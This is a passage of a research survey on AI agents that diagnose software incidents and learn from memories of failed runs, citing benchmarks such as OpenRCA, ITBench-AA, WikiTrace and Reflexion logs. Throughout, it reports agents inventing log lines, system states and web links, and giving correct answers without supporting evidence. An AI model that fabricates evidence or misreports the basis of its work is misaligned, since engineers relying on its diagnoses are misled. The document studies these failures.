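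*Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025) later compared the value of failures and successes more directly by training a language model to predict what a reaction produces. Ordinary training on only 22 successful reactions left accuracy at 54.9%, no better than before. Also using 748 failures, through a reward that favored predictions resembling successes, raised accuracy to 58.6%. Adding 198 successes instead of the failures helped far more, raising accuracy to 68.5% with ordinary training. With all 220 successes, the method that also used failures reached only 63.2%.

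On a second dataset, from laboratory screenings, using failures helped slightly even when successes were plentiful (89.1%, against 87.7% without them). The value of failures therefore depends on the data as well as on the number of successes. For an agent, this suggests that rejected diagnoses matter most for new or rare faults, where the team has few confirmed repairs to learn from.

Records of failed experiments are still hard to obtain in chemistry. For *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019) had to reconstruct a typical series of failed attempts because chemists usually don't report them. Software teams can collect such records more easily because a harness can save every attempt automatically.

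### When a ruled-out cause becomes true

A rejection applies only to the incident in which it was made. Suppose the starting probabilities came from ten past outages, of which the pool caused four, deployments three, certificates two and a full disk one. The new outage adds a third certificate case, so for the next outage the pool starts at 4 in 11, or 0.36, and the certificate at 3 in 11, or 0.27. An agent that carried over the pool's 0.07 from the last incident would badly underrate the pool.

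A useful record includes the date and the conditions of the test. In Google's example of a web server that failed at about 800 connections, the engineers also recorded that it failed because its processes were waiting for one another to release shared data. With these details, another team can tell that the rejection doesn't apply if they need fewer than 800 connections or if someone has since fixed the waiting problem. An entry about a connection pool could read "12 of 100 connections in use at 9:40 during the outage", with the date and the version of the service.

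A list of wrong answers also does not supply the right one. Ruling out three possible causes leaves only one if there were four, but almost all of them if there were a thousand. Elimination can mislead if the true cause is not on the list. Xu and colleagues propose a method that discards hypotheses the feedback contradicts, and it is guaranteed to succeed only if the true hypothesis is among those it considers.

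Suppose the agent had never considered the certificate. With the same proportions among the other three causes, the pool would start at 0.5, the deployment at 0.375 and the disk at 0.125. After the engineer rejected the pool, the deployment would rise to 0.675. Both her rejection and the agent's use of Bayes' rule would be correct, but the agent would now be fairly confident in another false cause. A correction that mentioned the certificate would have added the missing possibility.

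## Tests of whether agents find real causes or invent them

Psychologists use the word "confabulation" mainly for a symptom of memory disorders. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a man with damage to the frontal part of his brain. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but it has been 30 years. When asked how he can already have four children, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry gives both answers sincerely, filling gaps in his memory with guesses that fit what he knows. Psychologists call his second answer a secondary confabulation because it defends the first against a challenge.

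*Monitoring what is real* proposes that memories carry no label of their origin, so people have to infer where they came from. On this theory, a memory rich in sound, colour and place probably came from perception, while one with traces of mental effort probably came from imagination. *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring* notes that confabulating patients find this inference hard and sometimes mistake imagined events for real ones.

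A language model can also treat text it wrote earlier as something it observed, as with the invented log line in the connection-pool example. But a trajectory, unlike a memory, has labels from the harness that show which text came from a tool and which from the model.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, but an agent's confident wording is no evidence of a feeling. Patients also don't fill every gap. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that they do not confabulate when asked what they did on 13 March 1985, a question to which healthy people answer "I don't know". Calling an agent's output "confabulation" therefore describes what it looks like but doesn't show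 that a similar process produces it. Still, *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that a confabulation can happen to be true, and an agent can likewise name the right cause on invented evidence.

### Six open-weight models on simulated faults

Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses, which took 228 days of computing time, to test how well language models reason about faults. They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 billion to 104 billion weights. The faults came from two microservice systems, which are applications made of many small programs, called services, that send each other requests. A fault in one service often causes errors in another. The easier dataset has 152 faults of 5 types in a system of 24 components, and the harder one has 148 faults of 15 types in a system of 60 components.

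Riddell and colleagues used standard statistical methods to reduce the logs, measurements and request records to a list of alerts, so the models did not have to search through raw data. The researchers also mapped which components depend on which. For each fault, a model had to give three ranked hypotheses, each with a location, a fault type and the path along which the fault had spread.

In the single-pass baseline, the model received the alerts and the whole map at once and answered immediately. In the first agent workflow, ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and looking things up with tools. In the second, Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan and carried it out step by step, adjusting it along the way. One of the six models could not use tools and ran only in the baseline.

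Qwen 3, in its version with 32 billion weights, was best at naming location and type together. The table shows how often at least one of its three hypotheses was right:

| Qwen 3 (32B) | Easier: location | Easier: type | Easier: both | Harder: location | Harder: type | Harder: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 52% | 51% | 36% | 22% | 24% | 7.4% |
| ReAct | 47% | 63% | 35% | 24% | 25% | 8.8% |
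| Plan-and-Execute | 46% | 58% | 30% | 24% | 21% | 6.1% |
| Random guessing | 30% | 60% | 6% | 5% | 20% | 0.4% |

The best results for location and type together, 36% and 8.8%, are 6 and 22 times what guessing would achieve. On the harder system, an engineer who read all three suggestions would still find the right one in fewer than one incident in eleven. The results for type alone are close to chance, but the comparison slightly favors the random guesser, which always names three different types, while a model may repeat one.

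Giving the models tools did little for accuracy, and it hurt the smallest ones. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, had the right location among its three answers in 31% of easier cases in a single pass, 23% with ReAct and 5% with Plan-and-Execute. Most of its Plan-and-Execute runs ended in errors. Tools helped some models name paths that exist on the map. For Llama 3.3, the share of easier cases with such a path rose from 61% in a single pass to 78% with Plan-and-Execute. But this measure only checks that the components are connected, so the fault may have taken a different route.

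### Which reasoning failures go with wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues drew up their list of 16 reasoning failures from 170 of the models' outputs. They then had GPT-5, which was not one of the models they tested, label the failures in 3,073 runs.

Besides fabricated evidence, such as the invented timeout in the connection-pool case, four of the failures matter most here. An agent makes a spurious causal attribution when it asserts a link that neither the alerts nor the map supports, such as naming as the cause a full disk on a machine that the order service never uses. It may also write down what a log search would probably return and treat that as the actual result. Anchoring means settling on the pool at the start and neglecting other causes. Failure to update belief means still blaming the pool after a count shows only twelve of a hundred connections in use.

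The average run contained about five of the 16 failures. The most common group was fabricated evidence, weak evidence, unsupported causal links and causes that came after their supposed effects.

Riddell and colleagues compared runs with and without each failure to find out which failures go with wrong answers. The clearest warning signs were anchoring, failure to update belief, arbitrary selection of evidence, and repetition without progress. When any of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative drop of at least 45%. Fabricated evidence is not among these four, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the evidence behind it exists.

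Two failures, relying on weak evidence and blaming the component that showed the symptom, even seemed to correlate with correct answers. Riddell and colleagues trace this to their rule that every answer must contain three hypotheses. A model with high confidence in the expired certificate would list it first, then add the pool and the disk, both poorly supported, to complete the list. The run would count as correct because one hypothesis was right, and as a reasoning failure because the other two were weak.

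ReAct runs in which the agent treated assumed tool outputs as fact were correct more often than other ReAct runs, but Plan-and-Execute runs with this failure were correct much less often than those without it. About 69% of the affected Plan-and-Execute runs also hit an execution error, compared with 7% of the affected ReAct runs, so execution errors probably explain much of the difference.

All these figures are associations. A difficult fault could make a model both fixate on one idea and answer wrongly, without the fixation causing the wrong answer. The study included no leading commercial models, and every case had exactly one fault, whereas real outages can have several. Two of the researchers checked GPT-5's labels on only 30 runs, although agreement was high (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level).

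### How accurate current models are

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a set of 335 failures from three business software systems. In January 2025, the best AI system solved 11.3% of them. Models have since become far more accurate. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 cases from eight public datasets and let models investigate them freely. Running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right component as its first answer in 87.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 86.7%, against 5.5% for random guessing. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Riddell and colleagues, who also required models to name the type of fault. Bi and colleagues did not have the budget to test Claude Fable, Claude Opus or Gemini Argon.

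They also tested five published diagnosis agents whose programs fix part of the investigation in advance. On the three cheaper models used for this comparison, those agents averaged 16% to 53%, while the freer harnesses averaged 65% to 77%. In one case, a shop's cart service logged 609 refused connections to the inventory service during the fault, up from 43 before it. The inventory service logged no errors because requests had stopped reaching it. The free harnesses found the refusals and named inventory. The published agent FoA, whose procedure had no step for reading logs, blamed the cart.

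If an engineer rejected FoA's answer, the lesson "do not confuse a symptom with its cause" would be true but would miss the point, since the agent never saw the decisive log lines. A useful record of the rejection would include what the agent had read. (The comparison may be somewhat hard on FoA, because Bi and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description and withheld the type of fault, which its original alerts included.)

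A single rejection may also be due to luck. When Bi and colleagues ran every case three times, a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, had mixed results on about a third of the cases, solving them in some runs but not in others. GPT-6.1 Sol had mixed results on only 7% to 8%. With the weaker model, a team that recorded one wrong diagnosis could conclude that the agent cannot solve a problem it would have solved on the next try.

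Some tests include incidents in which the suspected kind of cause is absent. In Edge Delta's *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?*, the model has to name the code change that caused an outage, or answer "none". Eight of the 36 incidents were not caused by a code change, including one caused by an expired certificate. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were right in every trial. Smaller models often blamed a change that had not caused the outage. On the eight incidents not caused by a code change, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in 29% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 25%.

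A model could get full marks on those eight by always answering "none", so a score on them means little without the other 28. The small model gpt-oss-20b, for example, was right in 54% of trials on the eight but only 22% overall. Edge Delta, which designed the test, also sells an agent for incident response.

Scores are much lower when a model has to find every cause. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 incidents and asks the model to list all the components responsible for each. A model scores zero if it misses one, and wrong answers lower its score, so naming both true causes and two components that weren't responsible earns 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 47%, when the benchmark launched in May 2026. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first, at 56.2%. GPT-6 Astra, which made no mistakes on Edge Delta's test, is not among the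 top three.

Longer investigations did not lead to higher scores in the launch results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated too long tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes.

### Right answers without enough evidence

None of these scores measures whether a model had good grounds for its answer. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, measured this by planting faults in databases and recording which items an agent opened. In one case, a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates, so a report gives daily revenue as $124 million when it should be $127 million. One agent might trace the wrong figure back through the payments to the exchange-rate table, while another might read only the report and a log, then guess that table. Kwok and colleagues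 count a correct answer as unsupported if the agent inspected less than half of the expected evidence.

The seven commercial models in the comparison found the right cause in 20% to 69% of runs, but between 15% and 23% of each model's correct answers were unsupported. Even the most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave correct answers without support 15% of the time it was right.

All 75 unsupported answers came from cases with an explicit error message, which can reveal the cause through its wording. When a figure was wrong but no error message appeared, all 105 correct answers had enough supporting evidence. The measure is imperfect because it accepts only one route to each answer, so it can penalise an agent that took another valid one, and because an agent may open a table without using its contents.

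*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 500 incidents. On average, 11 frontier models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About a fifth of the partly or fully correct answers therefore lacked a sound explanation.

An unsupported answer may be just a guess, with no invented evidence. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for invention more directly. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-Plus in the same harness on 500 incidents, and the models found the faulty service in 90.0% and 79.2% of cases, respectively. The researchers then read all the failed runs. In 82% of Claude's 50 failures and 20% of Qwen's 104, the model had made up a system state outside those the task allowed and used it to explain the fault.

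That is 41 runs for Claude and 21 for Qwen, so the model that failed less often invented causes in more of its runs. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a team that switches to a stronger model will have fewer rejected diagnoses to record, but more of them will contain inventions. The evidence is limited, however, because Lu and colleagues compared only two models, both of which have stronger successors, and did not look for inventions in the successful runs. An invented state is also not quite the same as an invented log line.

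Claude's explanations were incomplete even when its answers were correct. Lu and colleagues scored each model's account of how the fault had spread against the true links between services, lowering the score for every missing or false link. Claude averaged 0.67 out of 1 when it had named the right service.

Lu and colleagues also used their catalogue of failures to improve the agents. They added a summary of the available data before the first query, and instructions to check for common mistakes at the start and again before the final answer. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset they tried. In the one test they repeated five times, it rose from 43.5% to 52.5%.

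This is evidence that failed runs can improve later work when people analyse them carefully. But the agents also received extra information and, in the repeated test, processed almost twice as much text. Lu and colleagues did not compare their checks with general advice written without failed runs. The checks worked better against skipped steps than against misreadings. On one dataset, the share of runs that claimed an untested link between two services fell from 57% to 45%, while the share that misread what a measurement meant stayed about the same (from 12% to 14%).

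The clearest figures on invented evidence come from agents that search the web and write reports. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked six of them, including products from Google and OpenAI. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because Zhan and colleagues chose the 100 tasks to provoke such errors, and a quarter of the tasks had no answer. Fewer than 2% of planned steps built on an earlier invention in the five agents for which they could measure this.

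### When the agent explains its own failure

After rejecting a diagnosis, a person may ask the agent what went wrong and save the reply as a lesson. They could instead look for the mistake in the trajectory. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx, a tool that searches a failed run for the first error the agent could not recover from.

AgentRx first converts the log into a standard format. It then writes rules that a program can check, based on the descriptions of the agent's tools and the policies the agent must follow. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent must not delete data without the user's confirmation. Each rule has a condition that determines when it applies, so the program would check this one only at steps that delete something. AgentRx lists every violation with the evidence for it. A language model then reads the list, picks the decisive step and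 assigns the error to one of nine types, which include inventing information and misinterpreting a tool's output.

Microsoft tested AgentRx on 115 failed runs, some from real incident response, in which people had marked the decisive step. AgentRx located that step 23.6 percentage points more often than a language model simply prompted to find the error, and it identified the type of error 22.9 points more often. Microsoft's announcement gives only these improvements, so it doesn't show how often AgentRx is still wrong.

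A suitable rule for the connection-pool case would require every log line the agent quotes to appear in an earlier tool result. Like Meta's rule on citing sources, this rule would not catch a wrong causal link such as the one in the lost-cache incidents.

An agent's account of its own mistake usually covers both where the error happened and why. Anyone with the trajectory can check a claim about where, such as "I first mentioned the timeout before I had searched the logs". For a claim about why, such as "I assumed there was a timeout because the search returned nothing", they can confirm that the search returned nothing, but not that this led the model to invent the timeout. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's stated reasoning often does not reflect the real cause of its answer. The agent's explanation could therefore be like Henry's story about adoption, a plausible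 defence of an earlier false statement.

Engineers could test such an explanation by changing the supposed cause. They might run the same case 50 times with an empty search result and 50 times with a harmless log entry instead. If the agent invented a timeout about equally often in both sets, the explanation would probably be wrong. If it did so mainly after empty results, the explanation would gain support, and the team would know which situation to guard against.

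Few teams will do this for every rejected diagnosis. When they don't, a safer note would include only what a reader can confirm from the trajectory, for instance that the quoted line first appears in the model's reasoning at step 6 and in no tool result. If the note also includes the agent's untested reason, that reason should be labelled untested, because a later agent may otherwise read it as an established fact.

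## Experiments in which memory of failed runs helps

Several experiments have tested what failed runs add to an agent's external memory while the model's weights stay the same.

### How an agent learns through memory

To learn through memory, an agent first works through a task, and the harness saves the trajectory. A person, an automatic test or a second language model labels the run a success or a failure. A language model then reads the trajectory with its label and writes one or more lessons, which the harness stores. When a new task arrives, the harness retrieves either all the lessons or those that seem relevant, often chosen by embedding similarity. The agent works on the new task with those lessons in its prompt.

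The label does not show why a run failed, so the model writing the lesson has to guess. It might wrongly conclude from the rejected connection-pool diagnosis that the pool never causes order errors.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used only failed attempts. After each one, the agent wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and tried the same task again, with up to three reflections in its prompt. In a text game about household chores, it solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds of retries, while an agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On questions that came with their source text, adding a written reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the model its latest attempt alone. The agent was repeating the same task, though, so a note about which drawers it had already searched was enough to help.

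Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, carried lessons over to new tasks. Their system uses failed runs only to write rules, which a model does by comparing a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. The model also looks for habits that several successful runs share. Each rule starts with a score of two, which the model raises or lowers after reading more runs, and the system deletes a rule whose score reaches zero. For a new task, the agent receives all the rules and examples of similar successful runs, but no failed runs.

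In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from both successful and failed runs, without needing to pair them. On simulated shopping websites, their agent completed 46.5% of tasks with lessons from successes and 49.7% when it also had lessons from failures. That is a gain of about six tasks, out of fewer than 190. An older method stores procedures from successful runs for the agent to copy. Adding failed runs gave it bad examples and lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%.

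### Lessons that the agent can check

None of these three methods lets the agent look up the run behind a lesson. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory system, WikiTrace, that does. For each past run, a model reads the task, the trajectory and the outcome, then writes at most three lessons and a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. Each lesson describes what to do and when, and links to the summary and the unchanged trajectory. The system never merges or deletes lessons, so some may contradict each other.

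At the start of a new task, the agent receives every lesson and a list of the three most similar past runs. The prompt tells it to go back to the source run in any of these cases:

- the lesson lacks a detail the agent needs in order to act
- the lesson comes from a failed run
- two lessons disagree
- an action has just failed

The prompt also includes a warning that the summary of a failed run contains a guess about the cause of the failure, "and that guess is often wrong". The agent should use a failed run only to learn which action to avoid, and should never reuse its plan.

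So an agent that doubted the lesson about the connection pool could open the old trajectory and find that the quoted log line was invented.

Lee and colleagues measure help and harm separately, because an average can hide both. An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks without memory and 85 with it may have gained 5 and lost none, or gained 15 and lost 10. They run each task three times without memory and take the majority outcome. Gain is the share of usually failed tasks that the agent solves with memory, and Regression is the share of usually solved tasks that it fails with memory. In PlanCraft, a test of crafting in Minecraft, the agent usually failed 75 of 200 tasks. With WikiTrace it solved 52.7 of those 75 on average, a Gain of 70%, and failed 3 of the other 125, a Regression of 2%.

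The experiment used eight sets of tasks from five benchmarks. Three benchmarks are text games (household chores, science experiments and PlanCraft), and the other two simulate everyday apps and an online shop's customer service. For each benchmark, the memory came from 38 to 54 practice runs. Lee and colleagues ran every test three times with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The most important comparison was with a second agent that received the same lessons without the links or the instructions to check them.

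| Tasks | No memory | Lessons without links | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores, familiar rooms | 94.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Household chores, new rooms | 94.3 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| Science experiments | 83.7 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Crafting, familiar items | 72.3 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| Crafting, new items | 56.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| Customer service | 86.8 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| Apps, standard tasks | 75.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
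| Apps, harder tasks | 72.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Average | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

The lessons account for 7.5 of the 10.7 points gained, and the links with their instructions account for the other 3.2. In customer service, the lessons without links did slightly worse than no memory, and WikiTrace's lead there is smaller than the variation between its own runs. ExpeL, ReasoningBank and the older method of stored procedures averaged only 80.3 to 81.7. However, the comparison puts ExpeL at a disadvantage, because each practice task had only one attempt. That left no pairs to compare, so ExpeL could learn only from successes. On the crafting and science tasks, a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, averaged 71.2 without memory, 90.9 with unlinked lessons and 92.7 with WikiTrace.

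Lee and colleagues attribute the 3.2-point improvement to the source runs. Part of it may have come from the warnings in the prompt, which the agent with unlinked lessons did not receive. In the text games, WikiTrace outscored the unlinked lessons by 0.6 to 12.4 points even in runs where the agent never opened a source, and in those runs the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. It may just have become more selective about which lessons it used. Testing a third agent with the warnings but no links would have shown how much of the improvement came from the warnings.

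Opening a lesson's source helped most when something had already gone wrong. WikiTrace led the unlinked lessons by 10.4 points when the agent opened a source after a failed action, an unexpected result or a doubt about a lesson, and by 3.7 points when it was only checking as a precaution. In 24% of the runs in which the agent opened a source, it corrected a lesson as a result. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. With WikiTrace, the agent read the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task. The agent with unlinked lessons followed the wrong lesson and failed.

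The checking adds fairly little to the cost, as a task with WikiTrace costs 1.17 times as much as one with unlinked lessons. However, every lesson goes into the first message, so the prompt grows with the memory. A large collection would need a retrieval step, which Lee and colleagues have not built.

### What the failed runs added, and what they risked

On the crafting and science tasks, Lee and colleagues also built memories from successful runs only, from failed runs only and from both. Failed runs alone gave better scores than successful runs alone, and both together gave the best, with or without links. There were probably fewer failed runs than successful ones, since the agent solves most of these tasks without memory. If so, the agent gained more from each failed run than from each successful one.

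Unlinked lessons from failed runs alone also had the highest Regression, at 9.3% in crafting and 9.4% in science. With lessons from both kinds of run, the rates were about 5% and 8%. Links reduced the rates for failed runs alone to 7.1% and 8.9%. The half-point drop in science amounts to a single run, because there were 71 tasks with three runs each.

Even without memory, an agent sometimes fails tasks it usually solves. Lee and colleagues measured this by running the agent three more times without memory, and it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. That figure averages all eight sets of tasks, so it is only a rough baseline for the crafting and science results, but against it even the riskiest lessons did not clearly do more harm than chance. With both kinds of run in memory, average Regression across the eight sets was 6.5% for unlinked lessons and 4.5% for WikiTrace, so good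 lessons made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already do.

To find out how memory causes failures, Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which the agent had solved a task three times out of three without memory but failed it with memory. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the failed run with a successful one and looked for the point where they parted. In 52% of the cases, the agent had followed something in its memory:

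| What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Followed a wrong lesson | 70 |
| Misread or stretched a sound lesson | 45 |
| Applied a sound lesson to the wrong kind of task | 41 |
| Followed a sound lesson when memory held a better one | 28 |
| Failed for reasons unrelated to memory | 171 |

Wrong lessons are the largest single group among the 184 memory-related failures, but 114 of those failures involved sound lessons. In the online shop, for instance, one lesson correctly stated that an agent can change the items in a pending order only once. The agent concluded that it could change other things, such as the address, several times, and it failed the test when it changed the address a second time. Checking the lesson against its source would have confirmed it, though it might also have shown how narrow the rule was. The judging model worked from the agent's stated reasoning, so the causes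 listed in the table may differ from the real ones.

Wrong lessons can also come from successes. Of the 70, 31 came from ExpeL, which had learned only from successes in this experiment. One of its rules was that a task of examining an object under a lamp ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. In a successful run that led to this rule, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked it up. A later agent followed the rule, left a vase on the desk and declared the task finished.

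*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a study of robot tasks, found the same weakness in memories of success. Of 93 failures, 41 repeated positions stored in memory, but repetition alone doesn't explain them, because all 14 successes in a nut-tightening task also repeated stored positions. Another task was to put a pen in a holder. In four of the seven successful practice runs, the success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be standing in the holder. The resulting lesson recommended late adjustments, and the robot succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests.

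### What failures and successes each contribute

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) follows an agent through each stage of a task, because a single score doesn't show whether lessons from failure and from success help in different ways. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, received requests that needed several tools, such as one to look up a fact and another to check an email address. It had to search for suitable tools among hundreds, choose some and call them with the right details. After every 20 tasks, a model reviewed the runs without seeing the correct answers. It wrote lessons about what had worked and what had not, including failed steps within successful runs, and kept at most ten of each kind. The table covers 720 tasks for each type of memory.

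| Lessons in memory | Needed tools found | Calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures made the agent search more widely, and lessons from successes made it waste fewer calls. In one task with ten pieces of evidence to find, the agent without memory made one general search and chose 20% of the tools it needed. With lessons from failures, it made five separate searches and chose 80% of the tools, but took ten turns. With lessons from successes, it also chose 80%, but in five turns. None of these runs produced a fully correct answer.

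Searching more widely can also give an agent less reason to invent things. When asked to prepare a class presentation, the agent without memory made one broad search, found no tool for part of the request and made up plausible web links. With both kinds of lesson in memory, the agent searched for each part separately and found tools for all of them. This is a single example, but wider searching might also have helped in the connection-pool case.

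All three types of memory improved the final answers by more than chance would explain, but the differences among them could be due to chance. The study therefore does not confirm Lee and colleagues' finding that failed runs alone beat successful runs alone. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) partially supports that finding. Over ten rounds of learning in one environment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 72.6 with lessons from failures and 69.4 with lessons from successes. In another environment, it scored 22.5 with either.

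Agents with memories of both successful and failed runs scored highest in all of these comparisons. That might be partly because they had more lessons to draw on. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, the combined memory could hold 20 lessons, while the others could hold only ten. A fairer test would give every agent the same number of lessons and vary only the mix of successes and failures.

Another approach is to let experience decide which failures are worth keeping. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, give each memory a score, Q, for how useful it has been. After a run that used the memory, the score moves a fraction α of the way toward the result r:

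Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

If α is 0.1 and success counts as 1, a memory with a score of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success. When the system chooses among memories of similar tasks, it favors those with higher scores. About 12% of the memories in the top band (0.9 to 1) came from failed runs. Zhang and colleagues describe these as near-misses that contain a reusable approach. A failed run can thus leave useful advice, which its original label would not reveal. The method has trouble when the agent uses several memories at once, because all of them receive credit for a success that only one of them may have produced.

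### Lessons from failure followed by recovery

A run that fails and then recovers contains both the mistake and its repair, so the model writing the lesson has less to guess. Fang and colleagues' system turns trajectories into tips. For a recovery, it records what went wrong, how the agent noticed, what it changed and why the change worked. In their checkout example, the tip for a later agent is to recognise the error about a missing payment method, look up which methods are on file, add one if there is none and then retry. The tip also includes a warning against retrying without fixing the payment method. When two tips conflict, the system ranks tips from successful runs above tips from failed ones, and proven recoveries above untested advice on prevention.

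Fang and colleagues tested the tips with GPT-4.1 on new tasks in the simulated apps that Lee and colleagues used. The share of tasks completed rose from 69.6% to 73.2%. The tasks come in groups of variants, usually three, and the share of groups in which the agent completed every variant rose much more, from 50.0% to 64.3%. Among the hardest groups, it rose from 19.1% to 47.6% (from 4 to 10 of 21). The tips seem to have made the agent more consistent, although the largest gain comes from a small number of groups.

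The benefit depended on how the system retrieved tips. When it supplied tips from only the three most similar past tasks, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks, fewer than with no tips. On some easy practice tasks, tips lowered the agent's score from 100% to 94.4%, an early hint that lessons can do harm when the agent doesn't need them.

The experiment did not test recovery tips separately from strategy and efficiency tips, so their share of the improvement is unknown. Recovery tips do have a practical advantage, because they draw on records that contain the correction as well as the failure. In the connection-pool case, the agent's attempt failed and the engineer then renewed the certificate. A trajectory that included her correction and the end of the errors would be a recovery, but one that stopped at her rejection of the agent's attempt would contain only the failure.

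### Benchmark labels and human rejections

In all these experiments, a benchmark's checks or a model judged each run, rather than a person reviewing real work. A benchmark marks a task as failed when the agent does not reach the goal, but engineers also reject some correct proposals, as the closed pull requests showed.

ReasoningBank suggests that an agent's memory can tolerate some wrong labels. The model that judged the agent's runs agreed with the benchmark only 72.7% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy, the agent's success rate was about the same for any accuracy between 70% and 90%, and highest with perfect labels. But they created the errors by flipping labels at random, whereas human errors are likely to follow a pattern, such as approving every plausible report of a capacity shortage.

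The tasks are also mostly games and simulated apps, where the agent can try an action and see at once whether it worked. In one exception, Ouyang and colleagues had agents fix reported issues in code repositories, which requires finding the fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 57.4% of the issues with memory and 54.0% without it, but the comparison of memory with and without failed runs covered only the shopping websites. None of the experiments involved an outage in a running system, where a false explanation can go uncorrected much longer than a failed crafting step in a game. Lee and colleagues froze the memory before testing, so a wrong lesson could not influence new runs and lead to more lessons like it, as it could in a system that keeps learning.

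Real reviews might work better than the benchmarks in one respect, because an engineer can give a reason as well as a verdict. Researchers could measure the value of these reasons by storing the same rejected diagnoses with and without them, then comparing how agents with each memory handle the next set of incidents.

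## Experiments in which wrong explanations persist in memory

Unlike the agents that Lee and colleagues tested, many agents keep adding to their memory as they work, so one wrong lesson can lead to others. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) names self-reinforcing error as the central risk of memory that an agent writes about itself. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes a command always fails will stop using it, and so will never see it succeed.

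### A tomato instead of a mug

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for such errors in public logs of Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. The logs cover 134 household tasks in a text game, with up to 15 attempts at each. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. In 50 of the tasks, it failed at least once and wrote at least one reflection.

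The team's measure, the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR), is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one:

RRR = near-copies of an earlier reflection / (all reflections − 1)

A reflection counts as a near-copy if a program that compares the two texts rates their similarity at 0.85 or more out of 1. Suppose an agent writes five reflections on one task. The second is new, the third and fourth repeat the second with a word or two changed, and the fifth is new. Two of the four later reflections are near-copies, so the RRR is 2/4, or 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call the memory frozen when the RRR is 0.5 or higher.

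By this standard, memory froze in 16 of the 50 tasks. The agent needed an average of 7.6 attempts for those and 1.5 for the others. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection cannot repeat itself, while one that writes 14 has 13 chances to do so. The RRR also detects only repetition, so five copies of a true reflection would score 1, while a false belief reworded each time could score 0.

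To find false reflections, the team checked whether each one named the object in the task. None of the 121 reflections from the 16 frozen tasks did. In the most extreme case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The game restated the correct task at the start of every attempt. In other cases, the agent kept the right destination and replaced only the object.

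Whether an explanation names the object is only a rough test of whether it is true. "I should have opened the fridge first" could be true and useful without mentioning the mug, and "the mug was too hot to pick up" could be false despite mentioning it. Dixit and colleagues partly concede this. They took each object's name from the task's folder name, so a mismatch between folders and logs would also produce a zero.

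### The same tasks without memory

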